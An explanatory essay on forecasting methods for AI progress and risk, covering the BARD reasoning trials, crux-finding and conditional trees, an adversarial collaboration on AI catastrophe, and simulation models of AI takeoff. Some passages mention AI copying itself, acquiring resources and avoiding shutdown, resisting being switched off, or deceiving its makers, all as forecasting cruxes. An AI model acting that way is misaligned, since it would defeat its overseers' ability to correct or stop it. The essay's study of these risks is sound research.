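Two trials of the BARD software tested whether building a network helps people reason. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the programme that produced the software. The problems gave exact probabilities and had correct answers, so markers could score participants' reports.

Cruz and colleagues tested 59 people. Of these, 29 used a version of BARD for individuals and 30 wrote their answers in a word processor. Everyone had two days to work through three problems. One required participants to recognise explaining away, and another required them to judge how much a second piece of evidence adds when it may share the errors of the first. On the explicit questions, the BARD users earned 48% of the available marks and the others earned 20%. With marks for explanations included, the scores were 48% and 32%.

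The paper reports these gaps as Glass's delta, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the control group's standard deviation. It was 1.62 for the explicit questions and 0.85 overall, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. But the BARD group had three and a half hours of training to the control group's hour and a half, and its training was specific to networks, so some of the gain may have come from the training.

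*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the full BARD system, in which people build their own networks, then compare and discuss them anonymously. The study randomly assigned 256 people, 198 to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with ordinary office software. Both groups were trained, and those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve the problems exactly.

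| Problem | Average score with BARD | Average score alone | Glass's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 7.4 out of 13 | 3.5 out of 13 | 1.6 |
| Explaining away (harder half) | 9.8 out of 16 | 2.8 out of 16 | 2.2 for both halves |
| Dependent evidence (harder half) | 5.4 out of 16 | 3.0 out of 16 | 1.4 for both halves |

These are very large differences, but the experiment compared teams that had BARD with individuals who didn't. A team can catch mistakes and choose its best member's report whatever software it uses. Korb and colleagues think it very unlikely that teams with ordinary software would have matched BARD on these problems, but they didn't test any such teams. Cruz and colleagues' trial supports them to some extent, since BARD also helped people who worked alone. In Korb and colleagues' experiment, only 133 of the 256 participants completed the final week's task, although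 similar shares dropped out of both groups.

Korb and colleagues also describe an experiment on the arrows. People drew their own network for a problem, saw several alternatives that supposedly came from teammates, and could then revise their work. Their networks improved, with effects between 0.5 and 1.3. The researchers had chosen the alternatives in advance, so real teammates might help less.

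These trials are good evidence that a network helps people draw the right conclusions from numbers they already have. The gain was largest on the problem about explaining away. But the participants never had to estimate how fast AI will improve or how many criminals will use it. Korb and colleagues left the software's tools for uncertain probabilities to later research.

The trials therefore can't settle the dispute over SaferAI's method. A fairer test would use questions whose answers will be known within a year or so, such as how many ransomware attacks a country will record. Organisers could randomly assign experts to estimate the total directly, to estimate the parts of a network, or to do both and then reconcile the results. They could score all three groups once the actual figures were known. Forecasts of transformative AI may take decades to score, but forecasters could use the test's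 results to decide how far to split their own questions.

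## Finding the arrows that matter: cruxes and conditional questions

Filling in a large network can take experts weeks, and many of the numbers hardly affect the final forecast, so it helps to find out early which nodes matter. A *crux* is a question whose answer would considerably change someone's probability for the outcome in dispute.

### How strong is an arrow?

Three probabilities are enough to measure how much a crux matters to an outcome U: P(crux), P(U | crux) and P(U | not crux). The law of total probability ties them to the current forecast:

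P(U) = P(crux) × P(U | crux) + P(not crux) × P(U | not crux).

The current forecast is the weighted average of the two forecasts that a person might hold after learning the answer. The average change is therefore always zero, and someone who expects the answer to make her more worried should be more worried already. To measure strength, one has to ignore the direction of the change, for example by squaring it:

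expected squared change = P(crux) × P(not crux) × [P(U | crux) − P(U | not crux)]².

In the benchmark example, a pass raises the probability of transformative AI by 2035 from 35% to 50%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. The change is 0.15 either way, so the expected squared change is 0.0225. Learning whether scaling will keep producing gains changes the forecast by 0.25 either way, so its expected squared change is 0.0625.

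Another measure is how much uncertainty the answer removes. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim with probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy of a forecast is 1 bit at 50% and zero at certainty. At 35% it is 0.934 bits. A pass moves the forecast to 50%, which is less certain, so entropy rises to 1 bit. A failure lowers it to 0.722 bits. The average after the test is 0.861 bits, so the test removes 0.073 bits on average.

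The table adds an invented breakthrough that has a 1% chance of happening and would make transformative AI by 2035 almost certain.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance of "yes" | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" | Expected squared change | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI passes the test | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.0225 | 0.073 |
| Whether scaling keeps paying off | 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.0625 | 0.214 |
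| Whether the breakthrough happens | 1% | 95% | 34.4% | 0.0036 | 0.012 |
| Whether transformative AI arrives | 35% | 100% | 0% | 0.2275 | 0.934 |

The breakthrough would move the forecast four times as far as passing the test would, but by either measure it is worth only about a sixth as much as the test. This is because 99 times out of 100 the breakthrough doesn't happen, and the forecaster learns almost nothing because she already expected that.

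These strengths can't be added. Someone who already knows about scaling learns nothing more from the test, so the two answers together remove 0.214 bits, not 0.287.

A strong crux can also be useless for a decision. In decision analysis, the *value of information* usually means how much better a person can expect to do by learning the answer before choosing. Suppose a city could spend $30 million on preparations that would save it $100 million if transformative AI arrives by 2035. If the probability of arrival is 35%, preparing now gains the city $5 million on average (0.35 × 100 − 30). If it waits for the test and prepares only after a pass, it gains $20 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $10 million. The test is worth the $5 million difference. If the preparations cost only $15 million, the city should prepare even after a failure, so the test is worth nothing to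 it, although the result still removes 0.073 bits of uncertainty.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute uses "value of information" in a narrower sense, for how much someone learns on average about the outcome from an answer, regardless of any decision. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's researchers used this measure to find cruxes about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network that experts can learn to use in about ten minutes.

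The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each:

1. The expert gives a probability for extinction.
2. The expert lists events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each must have at least a 10% chance.
3. The expert picks the best event, adds detail and gives a new probability of extinction if it happens.
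4. The expert repeats the exercise for one or two later dates, following a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

Experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, despite the 10% rule and a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most valuable questions. When the researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions, they sometimes relaxed a condition to make an event more likely.

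Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, and those of colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose questions for a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove on average. The test in the benchmark example scores 7.8% (0.073 / 0.934).

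For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

| Question | Where it came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
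| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few raters the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

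The comparison favours the interviews because the same eight superforecasters had helped pick the best of the 75 questions, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Platform users also often pick questions because they find them interesting in themselves. The result is fair evidence that people find more informative questions when they look for them, but it doesn't show that hour-long interviews are the best way to find them.

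Some of the averages also depend on one person's answer. For the question about AI systems restricting people's rights, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25%, while the other seven answers average about 0.5%. It scores high even though the event is unlikely, because half of this person's total risk comes from worlds where the event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

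By expected squared change, the same answer would get only about 5% of the maximum. The information measure gives more weight to proportional changes in small probabilities. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from a companion project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defends using the information measure on the grounds that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

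Eleven experts who were more worried about AI each rated a few of the same questions. Their most informative question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI, one that does well on tests of both ability and safety, in 2070. A "yes" would raise their risk estimates by half on average, but it would lower the superforecasters' estimates by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest the superforecasters took "no aligned AGI" to mean there would probably be no AGI at all.

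Because cruxes overlap, the researchers also asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions about warning signs. The group's estimate of the risk would rise to about 11 times its current level if all four signs appeared, and fall to about a third of that level if none did.

### An adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues' project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk worked with 11 who were concerned about it. They read background material, argued online and summarised each other's views in video calls.

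The disputed outcome was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Group median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
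| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI risk as the reason.

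Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these and about an hour on each of four questions.

#### The best crux

The question that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

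| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR finds the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than before. To calculate the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's probabilities for the crux into a single probability of 22%. Using that probability, the gap shrinks by about one point on average. Their logarithmic measure of disagreement falls by about 5%.

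Yael has no reason to expect even that. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points when weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, because nobody can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction and Blake's forecast hardly moves. It falls to 20.9 points when weighted by Blake's 15%. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from the chance that Yael has overestimated how likely METR is to find the abilities.

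In principle a crux can resolve far more of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't. They disagree now only because one gives that transformation a 1% chance and the other 44%, so they will almost agree once they know whether it has happened. The real participants disagreed mainly about how high the risk would be given each answer. Whatever METR concludes, the median concerned participant would stay above 20% and the median sceptic would be at 1% or below.

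#### What else would change their minds

Each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The most informative question for sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more in 2030. The most informative question for the concerned was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their own estimates. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the researchers did so, and the question about them would therefore increase the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

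Some alarming events scored low because hardly anyone expected them. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave such disasters only a 0.25% chance. Some popular topics scored zero for the median person on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US would require developers to test AI systems before deployment.

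The cruxes explained so little for several reasons. Events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% also can't consistently expect to change her mind much. She can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for her entire 0.1%. Several cruxes together might explain more than any one does alone, but the participants didn't forecast combinations.

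The long-term forecasts suggest that much of the dispute is about timing and how bad the outcome would be. Both groups expect very capable AI this century and give similar chances to severe harm within 1,000 years. But the sceptics spread that risk over centuries and doubt that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone.

### Whether people update as they said they would

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but one appears to have resolved early. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. A panel of experts makes the formal ruling.

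The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Both groups expected it to change their forecasts little. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't. It has now happened, and if the participants updated as they said they would, the two groups are still about as far apart as before. No later survey of the 22 participants seems to be public, so nobody can yet check whether they did.

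The follow-up work has had other aims. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the 2023 collaboration. Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten questions from the interview project to public forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has also assessed the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament, but a person can forecast events accurately and still misjudge how those events will affect their other beliefs.

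The limited evidence suggests that people predict their own updates poorly. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet during the project three of them lowered their forecasts because of policymakers' response to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. In the conditional trees project, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. For 13 of the 15 questions in its main ratings, the group had predicted that a "yes" would have a smaller average effect than this. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been recent events or simply the exercise of thinking through the combinations.

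### Checking conditional answers

The law of total probability can expose answers that don't fit together. In both projects, participants gave P(U), P(crux) and P(U | crux), and the researchers calculated the remaining probability:

P(U | not crux) = [P(U) − P(crux) × P(U | crux)] / P(not crux).

The result can't be negative. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1%, gives a crux a 20% chance and says that the risk would be 1% if it happened. The worlds where it happens already contribute 0.2%, twice the stated total. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 such answers, about 2% of the total, while McCaslin and colleagues' survey asked people to revise theirs. (Group medians needn't obey the law, because each may come from a different person.)

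Calculating the last number can hide milder contradictions. Suppose someone whose forecast is 25% gives a crux a 20% chance and says it would raise the risk to 30%. The formula then gives 23.75% if the crux doesn't happen. Asked directly, she might say her forecast would stay at 25%. The interviewer could then point out that the four numbers conflict and ask which she wants to change.

Consistent answers can still be unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned participants' median forecast was that the two AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a slightly different version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast of 25%. One person answered 90% and another 6%. People may also imagine different events from the same words. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that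 defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

### Symptoms and causes

A high score doesn't mean a crux would cause or prevent the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues allowed arrows that weren't causal and didn't ask experts which arrows were causal. The question in Rosenberg and colleagues' survey could mean either "how would this event change the risk, with everything else the same?" or "how high would the risk be in a world where this event has happened?" The researchers think most people answered in the second sense. As in the earlier regulation example, a participant could therefore expect a safety law to reduce the risk and still forecast a higher risk if it passes. To compare policies, an interviewer would have to ask how high the risk would be if a regulator imposed safety tests regardless of how dangerous AI had become.

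One question was whether, by 2030, someone would build a capable language model that never describes violence, and would support this with both tests and robust theory. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 8%. Several said the theory was what mattered, because it would show that researchers understood how such models work. Getting the same behaviour from a better filter, without that understanding, would not make anyone safer, and neither would persuading alignment researchers to announce lower estimates.

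## Feedback, time and simulation models of AI progress

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. AI products also bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. If each variable has only one node, both processes form loops, which a DAG can't contain.

The reason is mathematical. Suppose a forecaster draws arrows in both directions between "AI is highly capable" and "AI research is fast", and gives each an 80% chance of being true if the other is true and a 20% chance if the other is false. Multiplying each node's probability given its parent, as the factorisation requires, gives 0.64 for both true, 0.64 for both false and 0.04 for each of the two mixed cases. These add up to 1.36, but the probabilities of the four cases must add up to 1. The forecaster also has no node to assess first, because each depends on the other.

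### One copy of each node per year

The remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each period, as Shachter did for prices and quantities. This year's price affects how much producers bring to market next year, and that quantity affects next year's price, so every arrow runs forward in time. Shachter adds that a graph without loops can represent any joint distribution, so ruling out loops doesn't limit the beliefs a forecaster can represent.

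An invented example applies this to AI. Progress comes in steps, and one step is what human researchers achieve in a year without help from AI. AI starts at level 0, and two rules apply every year:

research speed = 1 + 0.5 × AI level,

next year's AI level = this year's AI level + research speed.

Each year's AI level has an arrow to that year's research speed, and both have arrows to the next year's AI level.

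| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI level with feedback | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Research speed with feedback | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | |
| AI level without feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the feedback exists and gives it a 50% chance. That adds a node with an arrow to research speed in every year, and the expected level after three years is 3.9. In year 2, the forecaster surveys researchers on whether AI is speeding up their work. The survey has an 80% chance of showing a speed-up if there is one, and a 30% chance if there isn't, because researchers can misjudge their own speed. If it shows a speed-up, the probability of feedback rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%, and the expected level after three years rises to about 4.3. A survey in year 3 would also change the forecaster's estimate of research speed in year 2,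 although all the arrows run forward in time.

Because its arrows are causal, the graph can also predict the effect of an intervention. If the feedback exists and a regulator holds research speed at 1 in year 2, the final level falls from 4.75 to 4. Of the 0.75 steps lost, 0.5 are lost in year 2 and 0.25 in year 3, when researchers have weaker AI to help them.

Yearly copies understate the feedback because an improvement made in January has no effect until the following January. With half-yearly copies, the same rules give a final level of 5.6, and with monthly copies, 6.7. But monthly copies over three years require 36 nodes for each variable, which makes the diagram hard to draw and read. It is easier to write each rule once as an equation and have a computer repeat it.

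### From hypotheses to equations

A simulation model of AI progress uses equations to connect quantities such as spending, computing power and the share of tasks that AI can perform. In a hypothesis map like MTAIR's, the nodes are mostly disputed claims, and an arrow may mean only that one claim is evidence for another. A simulation handles feedback more easily than such a map, but it is of little use for questions such as whether an AI will deceive its makers, because nobody has an equation for them.

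Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a simulation to ask how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His measure of progress is *effective compute*, the computing power behind the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

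Tom Davidson's best guess is that automating every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. In his model, increasing effective compute by a factor of 10,000 would take about 12 years if AI did none of the research, but takes about five with the feedback from automation.

In the loop that the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, three equations calculate the output of the economy, hardware research and software research. These outputs determine how much capital, computing power and automation there is in the next timestep, as in the invented example.

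The research group Epoch AI programmed the model. The group's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 sets of inputs. The median time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The median date for reaching 100% was 2043. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the same equations give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

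Davidson's model assumes a rate at which people will increase spending on AI once they notice its economic potential. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), instead calculates spending as the amount an imaginary planner would invest to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. GATE has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns that compute into the share of tasks that are automated, and the third turns automation into economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

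By default, the planner knows in advance how much computing power each stage of automation will need. Users can instead make the planner uncertain. It then assigns probabilities to several possible automation curves and drops those that simulated events rule out. This is a small Bayesian network inside a simulation. It creates another feedback loop, because an uncertain planner invests less, which delays the evidence that would resolve the uncertainty.

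### The AI Futures model, step by step

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025 and has revised it since. The first milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones are a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The user supplies projections of the leading company's computing power and staff, and the model then repeats six steps:

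1. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies computing power C by software efficiency S.
2. **Automation.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI reaches 100% at some finite level.
3. **Coding labour.** The model adds up human and AI work on each task and combines the tasks. A task that AI can't do holds up the rest, and doubling the number of coders less than doubles the useful work.
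4. **Experiments.** Coding labour L and computing power for experiments K, each adjusted for diminishing returns, determine how many experiments the company gets through: X = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). The median value of ρ is about −0.15, which means that extra coders can only partly make up for a shortage of computing power.
5. **Research taste.** The model multiplies X by T, which stands for skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses.
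6. **Software progress.** Software efficiency grows at the rate dS/dt = S^(1−β) × X × T, and the new value of S goes back into step 1.

The exponent β represents how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing the last equation by S gives a percentage growth rate of XT / S^β. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the company needs twice the research effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. After full automation, progress speeds up by itself if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the effect of β. In 38% of the December version's simulations, taste alone made each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last. With median inputs, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

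The simulation draws the uncertain inputs at random, including β, the limits on how well computing power and labour can replace each other, and the rate at which AI's taste improves. One of the most important unknowns is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group originally estimated this from METR's *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. It extrapolated the trend to a horizon that seemed long enough to replace a whole coding staff.

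#### One input and 21 years

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticises this choice. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. One of them, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can alone move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine its value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

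The group replied that only a few of the parameters matter much, and that its website has a slider for each of the five most important. It agreed that it would like other ways to estimate the requirement, but said it had not had time to add them.

The AI Futures Project added two in its revision of mid-2026. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The number of doublings left is

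log₂ [(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 4.2,

which takes about 21 months and gives a date in spring 2028.

The forecast date is less sensitive to the present uplift than to the time-horizon parameter, although people disagree a lot about the uplift. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an April survey, but they probably exaggerate. The formula gives 13 months with an uplift of 4 and 44 months with 1.04, so the date ranges from the second half of 2027 to early 2030. This range is two and a half years, compared with 21 years for the time-horizon parameter. If employees always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, such as three, the doubling time is unaffected, because the reported value doubles as often as the true one.

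The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods use the same projections of computing power and the same people chose the inputs. The group concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Eli Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

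#### The dates

The forecasters don't adopt the model's output as it stands. Each one adjusts it for what the equations leave out.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Kwa's simpler model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | 50% by 2032 |
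| Halstead, mid-2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

Lifland's model run had a median of late 2030, to which he added about a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead's run gave a 70% chance by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, which he thought too confident. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier, from late 2029, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By November, the group thought that even a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 (see the opening section).

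Since mid-2026 these forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates, even if they accept every equation in the model.

### What a changed input means

When a user moves a slider in one of these models, the new result can reasonably be read as an answer to a "what if" question, since the equations are meant to describe how AI progress works. *GATE* lets users cap the size of training runs or tax hardware and see how automation changes. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power. This change also made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower, because better algorithms now have no effect until the company has trained an AI with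 them.

Some sliders, however, represent estimates of facts rather than actions a person could take. Cutting the computing power available after 2028 is an intervention, but raising the estimate of present coding uplift from 2 to 4 revises a belief, and the model then recalculates how far away the Automated Coder is. If a company doubled its engineers' uplift with a new tool, that would not show that the requirement for the Automated Coder had been lower all along. The website shows both kinds of input as sliders, so the user has to tell them apart.

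Even for a real intervention, the answer depends on the form of the equations, and the published models differ. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does unlimited amounts of them, while people move to the other half. If f is the share of automated tasks, total output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ now describes how well one task can replace another. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 gives a factor of 8. The AI Futures model uses −2 for coding, which gives 2.8. Kwa's model allows no replacement at all, which gives 2. These three models would therefore disagree by a factor of four about the benefit of the same automation, before anyone had argued about when it will happen.

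Changes to a model's structure can also move its forecast by years. The AI Futures Project used an earlier model for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. That model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's median inputs, the December model gave December 2031. New input estimates explain about two of the five years, and changes to the equations explain the other three. The old model had no term for the computing power that experiments need, had a bug that exaggerated the help from early AI, and assumed that doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress forever.

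The group's latest forecast is much closer to the discarded date than to the corrected one. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the old model will have been nearly right about the date, but that would not make its account of diminishing returns correct. Anyone who used the model to estimate the effect of a cap on research would have got the wrong answer.

Davidson's model also contained a less visible assumption, that a wider gap between tasks above 20% automation means a wider gap below it. The user chooses the effective compute needed to automate all tasks and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation, and the code calculates the rest of the curve from these. It sets the requirement for 5% automation below the requirement for 20% by a factor of gap^(2.5/7). Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than she thought, but leaves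 the requirement for 20% unchanged. The gap widens from 10⁴ to 10⁷, and the requirement for 5% falls by a factor of about 12. As a result, investors in the model notice AI's potential more than two years earlier. Davidson argues that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That may be true on average, but this user changed her mind only about the hardest tasks, and the model changed her estimate for the easiest ones as well.

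*GATE* lists the structural gaps in its own model. The model leaves out the supply of training data, which could make its automation dates too early, and AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its growth estimates too low. It also has a single planner instead of competing companies. It can therefore show how a tax on chips would change the best investment plan for society, but not whether the tax would make companies hold back their systems or rush them out. It also has no wages or interest rates that can be compared with real ones.

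METR's note says that testing the equations on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes the effect of automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025.

Kwa's own response to this uncertainty was to build a smaller model, in about 15 hours, with eight parameters. It drops the time horizon and research taste, and it assumes that AI never automates quite all of the work. Its two equations are

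dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E]).

L is human labour, which goes to the share 1 − f of tasks that AI can't yet do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further progress automates the rest. The inputs are educated guesses, such as 25% to 50% of tasks being automated in January 2026. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and it is most sensitive to β and v.

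Kwa concludes that the AI Futures model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The first claim has good support, since the small model gets a similar answer without the parameter that caused the 21-year swing. The second claim is stronger than the evidence, because both models assume that effective compute drives automation and that automation follows an S-shaped curve. Their agreement is not evidence that those assumptions are right.

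### Inputs that move together

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a joint distribution for its inputs, and the easiest choice is to draw each input separately. This is equivalent to a graph with no arrows between the inputs and, as with any missing arrow, it requires a strong assumption of independence.

The claim would be wrong in Davidson's model. If AI that can do everything is easy to build, the gap between 20% and 100% automation is probably small. Companies would also cross it quickly, because their largest training run would still use only a small share of the world's chips and they could raise that share fast. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap is either 2 or 6 powers of ten, and that progress covers either 1 or 0.5 powers of ten a year.

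| Gap | Progress per year | Takeoff | Probability if drawn separately | Probability if difficulty sets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 years | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 years | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 years | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 years | 25% | 50% |

Sampling the inputs separately halves the chance of a two-year takeoff and the chance of a 12-year one. The average changes much less, from seven years to six. A government that used these results to judge whether it might have only two years to react would greatly underestimate that risk.

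Drawing each input separately can also produce combinations that can't occur. Suppose AI that can do every task needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest training run. The gap between that AI and one that can do 20% of tasks can't then be a factor of a million, because today's AI could already do more than 20%. Davidson found that excluding such pairs lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000 and shortened the median takeoff from five years to four. Allowing for research being easier to automate than other work shortened it by another year in the simulation.

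METR's simpler model draws most of its inputs independently. Kwa notes that a date after 2036 would require both rapidly diminishing returns (a high β) and slow automation (a low v). If each had a 10% chance, independent draws would produce both 1% of the time. But both could result from a long tail of AI research problems that are hard for people and machines alike. If they always occurred together, the chance of both would be 10%. The claim that dates after 2036 are unlikely therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the inputs are related, which testing one input at a time cannot reveal.

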